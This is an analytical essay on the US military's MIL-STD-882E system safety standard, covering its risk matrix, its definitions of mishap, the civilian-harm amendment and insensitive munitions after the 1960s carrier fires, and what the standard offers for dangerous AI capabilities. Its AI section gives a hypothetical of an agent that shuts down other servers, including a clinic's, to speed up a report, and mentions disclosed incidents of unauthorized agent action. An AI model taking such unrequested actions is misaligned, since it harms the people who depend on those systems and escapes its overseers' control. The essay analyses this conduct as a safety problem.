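# System Safety for Weapons under MIL-STD-882 and What It Offers for Dangerous AI Capabilities

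## System safety and the problem of a system built to destroy

System safety is the engineering discipline that identifies hazards over the whole life of a system, from design to disposal, and reduces their risk to a level that a responsible authority accepts. The US military's main reference for it is MIL-STD-882, which the services and their contractors apply to weapons, aircraft, vehicles and software. The Department of Defense published the current revision, MIL-STD-882E, in May 2012 as *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012) and amended it in September 2023.

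Under the standard, an engineer who finds a hazard should first try to eliminate it. This is practical for many products. If a cleaning solvent poisons maintenance crews, for example, an engineer can specify a different one. Weapons engineers can only partly follow this advice, because a bomb has to be able to explode. The energy it needs to do so also endangers the crew loading it, so munitions engineers keep the energy and try to control when and how it is released.

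The Department of Defense's definition of system safety accommodates systems built to destroy. It aims at acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost", so engineers take the weapon's required effectiveness as given and make it as safe as they can within that limit. The standard also confines the word "mishap" largely to unintentional harm, so destroying a target does not count as one.

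### From ballistic missiles to MIL-STD-882E

System safety took shape in the Air Force around 1960. The Air Force already had a flight safety program, but it relied heavily on the pilot. When a part failed in the air, a skilled pilot could often compensate, land, and hand the aircraft over for repair. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) calls this older approach "fly-fix-fly". It did not suit large ballistic missiles such as Thor and Atlas. They had no pilot, and the failure of one small component could destroy the whole missile. Engineers had to find such failures by analysis before launch.

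The Department of Defense issued the first MIL-STD-882 in July 1969 and required a system safety program for all the products and systems it bought, according to Smith's *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (2008). That first issue sorted hazards by severity. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), known as 882A, added probability and made formal risk acceptance central to the method. The standard first covered software in detail in 1984, and in 1993 the department merged software analysis with analysis of the whole system.

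A larger change came with 882D, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000). The Pentagon was then rewriting its standards to state what it wanted and let contractors decide how to deliver it, and it removed the detailed task descriptions from 882. Government and industry users later asked for the tasks back so they could cite them in contracts. Smith expected the revision by the middle of 2009, but it appeared in May 2012 as 882E, which restored the tasks, raised the dollar thresholds for losses, expanded the material on software, and added a probability level called "Eliminated".

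The next revision has been slow as well. In 2021 the department chartered a working group to decide whether to revise 882E or replace it with a civilian standard. US law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where lawful and practical. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the group identified 31 candidates and set ten criteria that a replacement had to meet in full. Only one candidate, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, seemed viable enough for a detailed evaluation, and it failed. Among other shortcomings, it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require a program to obtain approval before exposing people to a known hazard. The department evidently regards both features as essential to the method.

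While that work went on, the Air Force, which maintains the standard, published Change 1 on 27 September 2023, mainly to address civilian harm. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that the working group's technical members had listed 62 gaps in 882E by October 2024. If the group recommended a revision and the department's standardization council approved it, the Air Force would prepare an 882F in increments and then turn to an 882G. Cancellation was still formally possible then. No 882F appears to have come out since. GlobalSpec's standards catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the most current issue, and a Department of the Air Force (2026) supplement dated 1 May 2026 still cites 882E.

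### The eight elements, followed through one hazard

A weapon program can come under 882E in two ways. A contract can require it, in which case the definitions and general requirements bind the contractor even if the contract names no specific task. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) notes that Department policy also directs a program's lead systems engineer to apply the 882E method. The method has eight elements, and a program may go back and forth between them. A hypothetical artillery shell that might detonate in storage illustrates each one.

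The program manager, who is a government official, and the contractor begin by documenting their approach (element 1). They record which safety requirements apply to the shell, pass these on to subcontractors, and define how the program will obtain formal acceptance of risks. They also set up a hazard tracking system that both the contractor and the government can access and that is kept up to date. Analysts then identify hazards (element 2). They examine hardware, software and the points where people handle the shell, and they draw on accident data from similar munitions. The analysis has to cover the entire life cycle, including years in a storage magazine as well as the minutes before firing, so they enter detonation in storage in the tracking system.

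For that entry, the analysts assess how severe the resulting mishap could be and how probable it is (element 3). Their first assessment, the "initial risk", stays fixed as a baseline for measuring later progress. They next list possible mitigation measures and estimate how much each would reduce the risk (element 4), which lets the program manager set a "target risk". The program selects measures based on cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and puts them into the design (element 5). Engineers must then verify that each measure is in place and validate that it works, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection (element 6). Both checks are needed because a barrier that matches its drawing may still fail to stop a fire from reaching the explosive.

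Some risk remains after these steps, and an official with the right authority has to accept it before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard (element 7). A single shell program may need several acceptances, such as one before a test firing and another before the shell reaches combat units. The program office then manages the risk for as long as the shell is in service (element 8). If the office learns from an accident report or a change in use that unintended detonation is more likely than the analysts thought, it revises the assessment and an official must accept the new risk.

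### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

The Department of Defense sorts mishaps into four severity categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. It is Marginal if it could make someone miss at least one day of work or cause a loss of between $100,000 and $1 million, and Negligible if it falls below those thresholds. The top category has no upper limit, so an explosion that kills one soldier and one that levels a depot and the town beside it are both Catastrophic.

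Probability has six levels, from Frequent to Eliminated, and each level has one description for a single item and another for the whole fleet or inventory. Improbable generally means less than one in a million. The main text does not specify the unit, such as item lifetimes, years or firings, and each program has to document the numerical definitions it uses. Where no good data exist, analysts use the verbal descriptions instead.

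A severity category and a probability level together make a code such as 1A, and the matrix turns each code into a level of risk:

| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
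| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

Detonation in storage could kill, so the shell belongs in the top severity row. Suppose the analysts start at Remote, meaning the event is unlikely but possible in the life of an item. The code is 1D and the risk is Serious. The program switches to a less sensitive explosive, improves the packaging, and brings the probability below one in a million, which counts as Improbable. The code becomes 1E and the risk drops to Medium. Further work may be worthwhile, but it will not change the rating, since one in a billion is also Improbable. Only hazards in the Negligible row can be rated Low.

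A mishap in the top row can fall below Medium only by reaching the Eliminated level, which the department reserves for hazards that are no longer present. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a mishap to that level. A shell filled with explosive cannot reach it either, because the hazard remains as long as the shell can do its job. Its storage hazard therefore stays at Medium or above, and an official has to sign for it.

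The choice between the item description and the fleet description can change the result even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the army stores 200,000 of these shells and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of detonating over its life in storage. The chance of at least one detonation is about 18 percent. An analyst would rate the probability as Improbable for a single shell, but might well rate it as Remote for the whole inventory, since Remote for a fleet means "unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur". The risk rating would then go back up to Serious.

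The matrix is also coarse in that it rates both an improbable fatal explosion (1E) and an occasional injury that causes a lost day of work (3C) as Medium, and only the code distinguishes them. Programs may tailor the definitions and the matrix with formal approval. A risk level does not dictate what a program must do about the risk. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, regard the standard as less prescriptive on this point than ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard for electrical and electronic systems, and propose borrowing safety measures and analyses from it. For software, the department does not treat probability as a sufficient guide, because past data cannot support an estimate, and instead considers how much control the software has.

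### The design order of precedence

The standard ranks the kinds of control from most to least effective, in a list called the design order of precedence. A program is supposed to use a weaker kind only where the stronger ones are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough.

The first choice in the standard's order of precedence is to eliminate the hazard by selecting a different design or material. Weapon programs can do this more often than the opening puzzle suggests, because many of a weapon's hazards have nothing to do with its purpose. Engineers can replace a toxic coating, and crews can practice loading with inert bombs, which carry no risk of detonation. But a combat round needs its explosive, so for that hazard engineers have to start with the second option.

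The second rank is design alteration, a change that leaves the hazard in place but makes a mishap less likely or less severe. Using less sensitive explosives is one example. The shell still carries enough energy to destroy its target, but a fire or a stray bullet is less likely to release it all at once. The third rank is engineered features and devices. A fuze interlock, which prevents the fuze from arming until it has sensed the conditions of a real launch, meets the department's definition of an engineered feature because it actively interrupts the sequence of events that leads to a mishap.

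Warning devices rank fourth. A heat alarm in a magazine doesn't change the explosive, and it helps only if people hear it and have time to act. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank last. A two-person rule, under which nobody may work alone on a nuclear weapon, is a procedure, so it ranks last however strictly a unit enforces it.

The Department of Defense does not argue for this ranking at length, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A less sensitive explosive remains less sensitive even when the crew is exhausted. An interlock has to work when it is needed, and everyone has to follow a procedure correctly every time. The lower a control ranks, the more it depends on things going as planned during an event that is, by assumption, unplanned.

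For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, the department adds that programs should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment as the only way of reducing the risk. Under this rule, a shell that might detonate in storage should have a stronger control than a handling manual. But the rule uses "should", while many of the standard's other requirements use the stronger "shall". Programs also have to reduce risk only within limits of cost, schedule and performance, and the program that would pay for a stronger control is the first to judge whether it is feasible. A program can therefore leave a grave hazard under a weak control without violating the standard. The main check at that point is the official who must accept the remaining risk.

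### The same puzzle in AI models

Developers of AI models now face a similar problem. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, and the search may be identical in both cases. A developer could in principle follow the first rank of the design order and build a model without the skill, but defenders would lose it too. The remaining controls keep the capability and restrict its use, which is roughly how munitions engineers have always had to work. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* page already lists autonomous systems and AI features among the reasons for developing the discipline further. The page covers AI as a component of defense systems, whose failures engineers can treat like any other hazard. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker has not failed in that sense, because it has done what its user asked.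 It remains unclear how much a method built to prevent accidents can contribute when the harm comes from a capability that works.

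## Which harms count as mishaps

MIL-STD-882E requires analysts to rate a harm's severity and probability, and an official to accept whatever risk remains, only if the harm counts as a mishap, because risk under the standard is always the risk of a mishap. How much system safety can offer for a capability that works as intended therefore depends heavily on a few definitions.

### What the definitions require

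The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as any existing or possible condition that could lead to an "unplanned event" causing death, injury, illness or damage. A mishap is an event or series of events that results in "unintentional death, injury, occupational illness", or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A safety-critical function is one whose "failure to operate or incorrect operation will directly result in a mishap" of Catastrophic or Critical severity. These are definitions 3.2.14, 3.2.20 and 3.2.32. The 2023 amendment added a definition early in the list, so each is probably numbered one higher in the current version.

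The word "unintentional" describes the harm, not the state of the equipment. Suppose a soldier is standing behind a shoulder-fired rocket launcher when the crew fires it, and the exhaust burns him. The exhaust went where the designers intended and nothing malfunctioned, but nobody meant to burn the soldier, so this is a mishap.

Malfunction matters only for the narrower idea of a safety-critical function. An engineer who listed only the functions that might fail would miss the exhaust. The department's broader term, "safety-critical", applies to any condition, event, operation, process or item whose mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical, whether or not anything has failed.

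MIL-STD-882 defines "safety" as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. The definition makes no exception for intended harm, so no working bomb could meet it. The standard limits its scope to unintentional harm through the word "mishap", which therefore has to distinguish accidents from the harm a weapon is meant to cause.

882E has 49 definitions, up from 14 in its predecessor. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E: Mandatory Definitions*, lists "hazard" and "mishap" among those critical to reaching agreement on the new text. She explains that the drafters added "unplanned" to the definition of a hazard to emphasize that mishaps are typically not planned events. The word "typically" is sensible, because planned events can also cause unintended harm. If a disposal team blows up old ammunition on schedule and the blast injures a villager, the injury fits the definition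 of a mishap because it was unintentional. It fits the definition of a hazard less well, because that definition requires an unplanned event and the explosion was planned.

The term "mishap" explicitly includes "negative environmental impacts from planned events". For example, if an army trains on a firing range for decades, the metal its ammunition leaves in the soil counts as a mishap, even though the firing is planned and the contamination is foreseeable. According to Rodriguez, the drafters wrote this exception so that environmental specialists could use the 882E method for their own risk assessments. The department can evidently extend the method to the expected side effects of normal use, but it did not write a similar sentence for harm to people.

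### Five test cases

Applying the definition to a single bomb shows where it gives a clear answer and where it does not.

| Case | Did the weapon fail? | Did the force using it intend the harm? | Is it a mishap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb explodes in a magazine | Not necessarily | No | Clearly yes |
| It hits its target as ordered | No | Yes | Clearly no |
| It hits its target and kills bystanders | No | No, but the commander may have expected it | Disputed |
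| It fails to explode and kills a farmer years later | Yes | No | Yes on the wording, but the duty to manage the risk is unclear |
| A crew aims it by mistake at friendly troops | No | The crew meant to hit what it aimed at, but did not mean to kill friends | Yes on the wording, though some would call it a command problem |

Even the easy cases, the magazine explosion and the ordered strike, depend on whose intentions count. If the intentions of the people at the target counted, every successful strike would be a mishap, because they did not intend to die. The loss of a magazine to a saboteur would not be a mishap if his intentions counted, since he meant to set it off. The department did not specify in the definition whose intentions matter, but the natural reading is those of the force that owns and uses the weapon. The same chain of command usually buys the bomb, stores it and orders its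 use, so the department had little reason to spell this out.

Read literally, the environmental exception applies even to the ordered strike. If a bomb destroys a fuel depot and the fuel runs into a river, the pollution would count as a mishap because it is a negative environmental impact from a planned event, but the deaths of the depot's guards would not count. The drafters probably did not intend this, given the purpose that Rodriguez describes.

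A mistaken attack on friendly troops is a mishap if the force's intentions determine what counts as one. The crew meant to destroy what it took for an enemy, and neither the crew nor anyone above it meant to kill their own side. The mistake also belongs in the engineering analysis, because the Department of Defense counts personnel as part of a system and analysts have to examine how people and equipment interact. The same reasoning applies to the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 and the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988.

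Department policy for autonomous weapons treats at least some bad decisions in combat, such as attacking the wrong thing, as something engineers can help prevent, not solely as a matter for training and command. As DeLuca and Vega summarize it, the policy makes the department's research and engineering chief responsible for test standards that focus on reducing the risk of "unintended engagements", where an engagement is the act of attacking a target.

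The farmer's death also meets the definition. Nobody intended it, the bomb failed, and analysts have to consider effects on "the public" as well as on military personnel. But the standard is hard to apply in practice, because it covers a weapon from design to disposal, and a dud in a field has left the inventory without anyone disposing of it. The program office is supposed to revise its risk assessments when it learns of new mishaps, but it may never learn of a death in a foreign village years after a war. It is also debatable whether the failed fuze counts as a safety-critical function, since a death so much later may not result "directly" from the failure. The department has dealt with unexploded submunitions through a separate policy.

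Bystanders are the hardest case. Suppose a commander orders a strike on an ammunition depot, expecting it to kill two people in the house next door. Their deaths are unintentional in the sense that he does not want them and would order the same strike if the house were empty. But he foresaw the deaths and accepted them as part of a planned event, whereas a hazard is supposed to lead to an unplanned event.

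Under the 2012 text, bystander deaths that the commander foresaw probably do not count as mishaps, while deaths that nobody foresaw probably do. The environmental exception supports this reading, because the drafters would not have needed special wording to include environmental damage if foreseen harm from planned events already counted. There is still a reasonable argument for counting the foreseen deaths, since analysts must consider the weapon's intended use, its operating environment and its effects on the public, and people living near targets seem to fall under all three.

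Awkwardly, if the commander had known from better intelligence that the family was there and had gone ahead, their deaths would no longer be a mishap, even though the same people would have died from the same bomb. The definition was evidently not written with this problem in mind, and the department did not address the problem directly until 2022.

### How Change 1 brought in civilian harm

In January 2022 the secretary of defense ordered a plan to reduce the harm that US operations do to civilians. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) followed that August. Most of the actions under its 11 objectives concern intelligence, targeting, training and investigations. Action 4.k, however, directed the Pentagon's acquisition chief to update 882E so that safety reviews of future weapons would consider features that help protect civilians, "such as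 render safe, pre-planned post-launch abort, and scalable yields".

These features match the difficult cases fairly well. A render-safe feature makes an unexploded weapon harmless, which could save the farmer. Post-launch abort lets the force call off a weapon in flight, for example if a bystander walks into view or the target turns out to be friendly. A scalable yield lets the force choose a smaller explosion, which may spare the house next to the depot. All three give people more control over a weapon that works rather than repairing a malfunction, though render-safe features also deal with a malfunction's consequences. A companion action, 4.m, called for a review of weapons already in the inventory.

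The work on 882E moved quickly. The Air Force had draft wording in June 2023, received comments in July and settled them in August. The department issued Change 1 three days before the plan's deadline at the end of the fiscal year. Hales describes the main edits:

- The foreword now includes "mitigating risk of civilian harm" among the department's commitments, which previously covered accidents to personnel, damage to property and the environment.
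- A new definition of civilian harm covers deaths and injuries of civilians and damage to civilian objects resulting from military operations. It also takes in wider effects, such as the loss of essential services, as far as practicable.
- The paragraph on identifying a system's requirements now gives civilian harm requirements as an example, beside those for insensitive munitions and electromagnetic effects.

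The new definition is broader than "mishap" in that it covers harm whether or not anyone intended or foresaw it. The two people in the house next to the depot are civilian casualties either way. It is less clear whether the farmer is one, because the definition refers to military operations "during the conduct of hostilities", and that phrase could apply to the bombing or to the death. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), a department-wide instruction that followed in December, has a similar definition. As quoted by DeLuca and Vega, it omits the reference to hostilities and so covers the farmer more clearly.

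Change 1 made civilian harm another source of the requirements that a program records at the start and writes into the weapon's specification, but it did not make civilian harm a mishap. Hales's account of the edits mentions no change to the definition of "mishap" or "hazard", and the new wording she quotes contains none of the three features from action 4.k.

This route is weaker than the one for mishaps. If someone has required a new missile to have an abort function, the engineers must record that requirement and design for it, but otherwise the paragraph gives them nothing specific to pass on. By contrast, analysts have to look for mishaps themselves, and an official must sign for any remaining risk even if no customer raised the problem. An engineer could still argue that unintended civilian deaths always counted as mishaps. Change 1 makes that argument easier by adding civilians to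 the foreword, but it does not settle whether deaths that a commander foresees are mishaps.

### What remains of the civilian harm program

The program that produced Change 1 has since lost most of its staff. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the action plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. That month the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed to cut or abolish the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the program's hub for research and training. The Army also proposed dropping the plan and the 2023 instruction. The secretary of defense had announced no decision by April 2026, but many offices had stopped work. The steering committee had not met since December 2024, and the Army had stopped paying for a shared database of civilian harm.

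The Pentagon's civilian-protection program shrank from just under 200 people to around two dozen, some of them part-time, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), which is based on ProPublica's reporting. The center alone went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year (The Intercept, 2026). Senior commanders had opposed eliminating the program. Nine chose the option that kept the most of it, and two asked to keep all of it. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restarting the program with 70 full-time staff, and by August a partial revival looked possible.

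Despite all this, the text of the standard remains in place. The inspector general's report, dated 13 May 2026, cites 882E as incorporating Change 1 and counts the update as progress under the plan. A 9 June memorandum from the Department of War (2026), a name the Pentagon now also uses, still lists the 2023 instruction among its references. Federal law still requires a civilian casualty policy and a working center.

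But the wording may have less effect now than in 2023. Change 1 depends on somebody identifying what a weapon needs to spare civilians, and the action plan gave much of that work to the center. The center was supposed to help commands identify the capabilities they required and to promote those that reduce harm. Only a few people are left to do this, so weapon programs will probably receive fewer civilian harm requirements for their specifications.

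Such requirements are still needed. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, a US strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to Defense One, early reports on the military's investigation attribute the strike to outdated intelligence. If they are right, the military targeted the school by mistake, and inspecting the weapon for defects would not have prevented the strike. Senators have asked whether the staff cuts contributed, but there is no public finding on that question.

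### Three kinds of AI harm

An army can usually leave "by whom?" unanswered because the people who own a weapon and the people who fire it work for the same organization. An AI developer, however, builds a model that large numbers of strangers use for their own purposes. Three hypothetical cases show how much this matters.

The first is a model error. A hospital uses a model to check prescriptions, and the model approves ten times the correct dose, killing the patient. The developer, the hospital and the nurse all wanted the right dose, so the death is unintentional from everyone's point of view. Checking the dose is also a safety-critical function, because an incorrect check can kill. The death is therefore a mishap, and the model is more like a faulty instrument than a weapon.

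Misuse is harder to classify because a harm the user intends can still be a mishap for the developer. Suppose a criminal asks a model to find a weakness in a hospital's software. The model finds one, and the criminal uses it to shut the hospital down. He intended this harm, so for him the model worked as well as a bomb that hits its target. The developer offered the model to people who repair software and did not intend the harm.

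The remaining case is unauthorized action by an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. For example, a company might ask an agent to make a slow report run faster, and the agent might free up computing capacity by shutting down other servers, including one that a clinic relies on for its patient records. The agent does this competently and the report runs faster, but nobody asked for the shutdown or wanted it. Developers disclosed real incidents of unauthorized action in 2026.

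Unauthorized action fits the definition of a mishap because the definition does not require a malfunction. No person planned the shutdown or intended the harm to the clinic. Under 882E, software is part of the system, so the relevant intentions are those of the people responsible for the system. People may disagree about whether an AI agent can plan or intend anything, but the classification does not depend on the answer. Engineers can then ask what allowed the agent to reach those servers, just as they would ask what allowed a rocket's exhaust to reach a soldier.

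There is a good case for judging misuse from the developer's point of view. The closest military comparison is the sabotaged magazine, and an army would probably include that loss in its safety records even though the saboteur intended it. The developer, unlike the hospital's patients, also controls the design. But a criminal chooses when to act and looks for the weakest protection, so past accident rates are a poor guide to what he will do next. This makes the probability half of the risk matrix hard to fill in. Weapons engineers deal with attempts at unauthorized use in a separate field, called use control.

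The definition of a safety-critical function creates another problem. When the model finds the weakness for the criminal, the function that searches for weaknesses has operated correctly. A developer can partly get around this by adding a safeguard, such as a check that refuses suspicious requests, and treating it as the safety-critical function. If the check lets an obviously criminal request through, it has failed, and engineers can analyze the failure in the usual way. But if a criminal's request looks like a defender's, the safeguard can work as specified and the hospital still shuts down.

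The department's rules for software fit misuse poorly as well. 882E sorts software into five categories by how much control it has over equipment that matters for safety. If the possible mishap is Catastrophic, software that acts without any chance for a person to intervene requires analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety testing. Software that only informs a person's decision can skip the analysis of design and code. An agent that directly controls dangerous machinery would probably fall in the strictest category. But a model that only answers questions would probably fall near the other end because a person has to act on its answers, even if those answers could help a criminal kill many people.

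## Insensitive munitions after the carrier fires

Fires involving munitions killed 206 sailors on three American aircraft carriers between October 1966 and January 1969. All three fires would count as mishaps under MIL-STD-882E. The Navy learned from them that better firefighting was not enough, because some munitions exploded before a trained crew could cool them, and it eventually set out to change the munitions themselves. AI developers can try something similar by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model or removing it afterwards.

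### Three fires in 27 months

On 26 October 1966, a magnesium flare ignited by accident aboard the USS Oriskany, off Vietnam, as her crew put away munitions after a night of flying. The sailor handling it threw it into a locker that held more than 250 others and shut the door. The flares ignited one another, and the pressure inside kept firefighters from opening the locker. After about ten minutes the doors blew out. Aircraft in the hangar caught fire, and heat and smoke spread forward into the living quarters. The fire killed 44 men, most of them aircrew. The crew pushed bombs overboard before the heat could set them off.

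Navy investigators found that a jolt could sometimes ignite this type of flare. The Navy court-martialed several sailors for manslaughter, but all were acquitted. The finding about the flares suggests that blaming the handlers would not have solved the problem, since the next crew would have worked with the same flares.

The fire on the USS Forrestal on 29 July 1967 can be traced to a shortage of 1,000-pound bombs, which the Navy was dropping over North Vietnam faster than factories could make them. The day before the fire, a supply ship delivered 16 old bombs, some of which were leaking after years in tropical heat. Forrestal's ordnance officers wanted to throw them overboard. The captain asked for newer bombs, but the supply ship had none, so he kept the old ones for the next day's missions and had the crew store them on deck, away from the main magazine.

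The next morning a power surge fired a rocket from a parked fighter. Two precautions should have prevented this. Crews were supposed to leave the rocket's electrical connection open and its safety pin in place until the aircraft reached the catapult. But a committee on the ship had agreed, without the captain's required approval, to let crews make the connection earlier because the rule was delaying launches. The pin was also missing, probably because the wind had pulled it out.

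The rocket's safety mechanism kept its warhead from exploding, but the rocket tore open another aircraft's fuel tank. Burning fuel spread across the deck, and at least one of the old bombs fell into it. The firefighters had seen training films in which a newer type of bomb lay in burning fuel for ten minutes without exploding, and they believed they had about that long. The old bomb exploded after roughly a minute and a half and killed most of the team. More bombs exploded, ten in all. They blew holes in the flight deck, and burning fuel poured through to the decks below, where 50 men of the night crew died in their sleeping quarters. The fire killed 134 people, injured 161 and destroyed 21 aircraft.

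Newer bombs were in the same fire. One exploded, apparently because an old bomb beside it did, while the others burned or went over the side. This is good evidence that a bomb's design affects how it reacts in a fire, although the old bombs had also deteriorated, which could explain part of the difference. The safety panel that examined the fire recommended more stable munitions, a remote-controlled firefighting system for the flight deck, better survival equipment and more fire training. The Navy also began reviewing the safety of weapons before they came aboard, and a standing board still does this.

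On 14 January 1969 the USS Enterprise was training near Hawaii. Hot exhaust from a small vehicle used to start aircraft engines heated a rocket under a fighter's wing until its warhead exploded and set fuel alight. Three more rockets exploded about a minute later, and the first bomb exploded about three minutes after the initial explosion. In total, the fire and 18 explosions killed 28 people, injured 314 and destroyed 15 aircraft.

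An airman on the Enterprise had noticed the exhaust and tried to warn others, but the deck was noisy and his colleagues may not have understood him. Investigators thought moving the vehicle by then might not have helped, because the rocket was already so hot. They recommended that starter vehicles vent their exhaust upward and use longer hoses, and that deck crews learn how hot munitions can get, and for how long, before they explode.

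By then the Navy had greatly improved its fire training. On the Enterprise, 96 percent of the crew and 86 percent of the air wing had attended firefighting school, compared with about half of the crew and none of the air wing on the Forrestal. The training probably saved lives, and the Enterprise fires were out in about four hours. But even a well-trained crew had only about three minutes before the first bomb exploded, which shows why training ranks last in the design order of precedence.

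### What an insensitive munition has to do

Changing the munitions took much longer. In 1979 the Navy started a program to develop less sensitive explosives, and further accidents in the early 1980s revived senior officers' interest. In April 1986 the Navy issued a master plan to convert its whole arsenal by 1995 "without significantly impacting operational capability", according to *Strike weapons and IM master plans published*, part of an online history of the effort.

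An insensitive munition reacts mildly to an accident and still works when used, so a shell filled with sand would not qualify. *Joint Enhanced Munitions Technology Program Changes and Insensitive Munitions* (Di Stasio, 2019) quotes NATO's definition from the agreement STANAG 4439, under which such munitions must "reliably fulfill their performance, readiness and operational requirements on demand" while minimizing the chance of accidental initiation and the damage that would follow.

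NATO's guidance for applying the agreement, AOP-39, grades reactions by violence. The worst is detonation, in which the explosive releases its energy in a supersonic shock wave. Below it come partial detonation, explosion, deflagration (a fast burn that can burst the case), ordinary burning and no reaction. "Explosion" in this scale is therefore milder than detonation, though still dangerous to anyone nearby. Testers expose the munition to six standard threats and compare its reaction with the worst one allowed:

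| Threat | An accident or attack it might represent | Worst reaction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast heating | A bomb lies in burning fuel | Burning |
| Slow heating | A fire burns in the next compartment | Burning |
| Bullet impact | Someone shoots at an ammunition truck | Burning |
| Fragment impact | A shell bursts near a storage site | Burning |
| Shaped-charge jet | An anti-tank weapon hits an ammunition store | Explosion |
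| Neighboring munition | One bomb in a stack detonates | Explosion |

The last test checks whether one detonation would spread through a stack. At least one of Forrestal's newer bombs would probably have failed it, though most of them withstood the fuel fire well.

Engineers can pass the tests in three main ways: choosing a less sensitive explosive, designing the case to vent pressure before it bursts, or protecting the munition with better packaging. All three rank second in the order of precedence. They mainly make an accident less severe. Because the Catastrophic category has no upper limit, an analyst who looked only at the 882E risk matrix could badly undervalue a design that saves the ship.

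The United States has its own test standard, MIL-STD-2105. IMEMG's *United States*, an undated page from a European industry group, lists revision D of the standard. Congress added a legal duty in December 2001. Section 2389 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Ensuring safety regarding insensitive munitions*, requires the secretary of defense to ensure, "to the extent practicable", that insensitive munitions under development or procurement are safe when exposed to "unplanned stimuli". The provision still had that number in the official text that the Government Publishing Office certified in August 2025.

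Read literally, the law applies only to munitions that are already insensitive and does not require the Pentagon to buy any. The Pentagon has read it more broadly. In *U.S. DoD Insensitive Munitions Program*, Melita left out the word "insensitive" when he quoted the law to explain the department's policy, and told his audience that the department's acquisitions had to meet the requirement.

### Waivers, cost and compliance

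In October 1985 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers from the services, set up a study group on an insensitive munitions policy for all the services. Weapon program offices objected from early on, and that same month a Navy team working on shortfalls in strike weapons questioned the policy's value in a talking paper, according to *Joint service Insensitive Munition policy*. The services still approved a joint policy in 1987.

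Their doubts about the schedule proved reasonable. In a later revision of its policy, the Navy acknowledged for the first time that the technology might not be ready for every munition by 1995. *Revision of the Navy Insensitive Munition policy* recounts that the Navy introduced formal waivers and required an annual review of each, so that programs could not get a waiver and then forget the problem. These waivers work much like risk acceptance in 882E.

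Waivers make the compliance figures hard to interpret. IMEMG reports that most US munitions comply with STANAG 4439, but only when munitions with exceptions approved by the joint council are included. A munition that would detonate in a fire could therefore count as compliant. Di Stasio, who managed the Pentagon's joint research program on insensitive munitions, gave more informative numbers in October 2019. Over about ten years, 33 munitions had become compliant and 111 had partly improved. The services' plans covered 143 munitions at the start of that period and 80 at the end. New compliance can explain at most about half of that drop, so the rest must have left the plans for other reasons. None of these figures gives the share of the stockpile, by weight or number of rounds, that would pass all six tests.

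The research has been cheap by Pentagon standards. In its fiscal year 2014 budget request, the Department of Defense planned to spend roughly $14 million to $15.5 million a year on the joint program. That excludes what each weapon program pays to redesign and retest a munition and change a production line, which is probably much more.

The more serious complaint is that insensitive explosives reduce performance, though the loss varies by weapon. When the Army approved a replacement for TNT in large shells in 2010, it claimed the same lethality with far less risk of an accidental explosion. The loss is greater in nuclear weapons, whose insensitive explosive holds about two-thirds as much energy by weight as the conventional kind. Designers therefore kept using the conventional kind in nuclear missiles and artillery shells, where weight and volume matter most. In 1991 only a quarter of the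 US nuclear stockpile used the insensitive explosive.

Supporters can reply that a weapon's performance includes whether the ship carrying it survives. Several of the standard threats, such as bullets and shaped-charge jets, are more likely to come from an enemy than from a careless crew. Melita therefore claimed "significant operational benefits" as well as better safety. This argument is strongest for a carrier or an ammunition ship, which keeps large amounts of explosive close to fuel and people, and weaker for a missile that spends most of its life in an isolated magazine and needs as much range as possible.

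The Pentagon has put more emphasis on weapon performance since 2019. In March of that year, its research and engineering office cited an "urgent need" for new capabilities and made each service responsible for its own weapons' insensitive-munitions requirements. According to Di Stasio, the research program in response replaced "Insensitive" in its name with "Enhanced" and gave priority to range, lethality and other kinds of performance. For blast and fragmentation warheads, it directed 71 percent of its fiscal 2020 applied research toward greater lethality. It still planned to use the safer technologies it had already developed.

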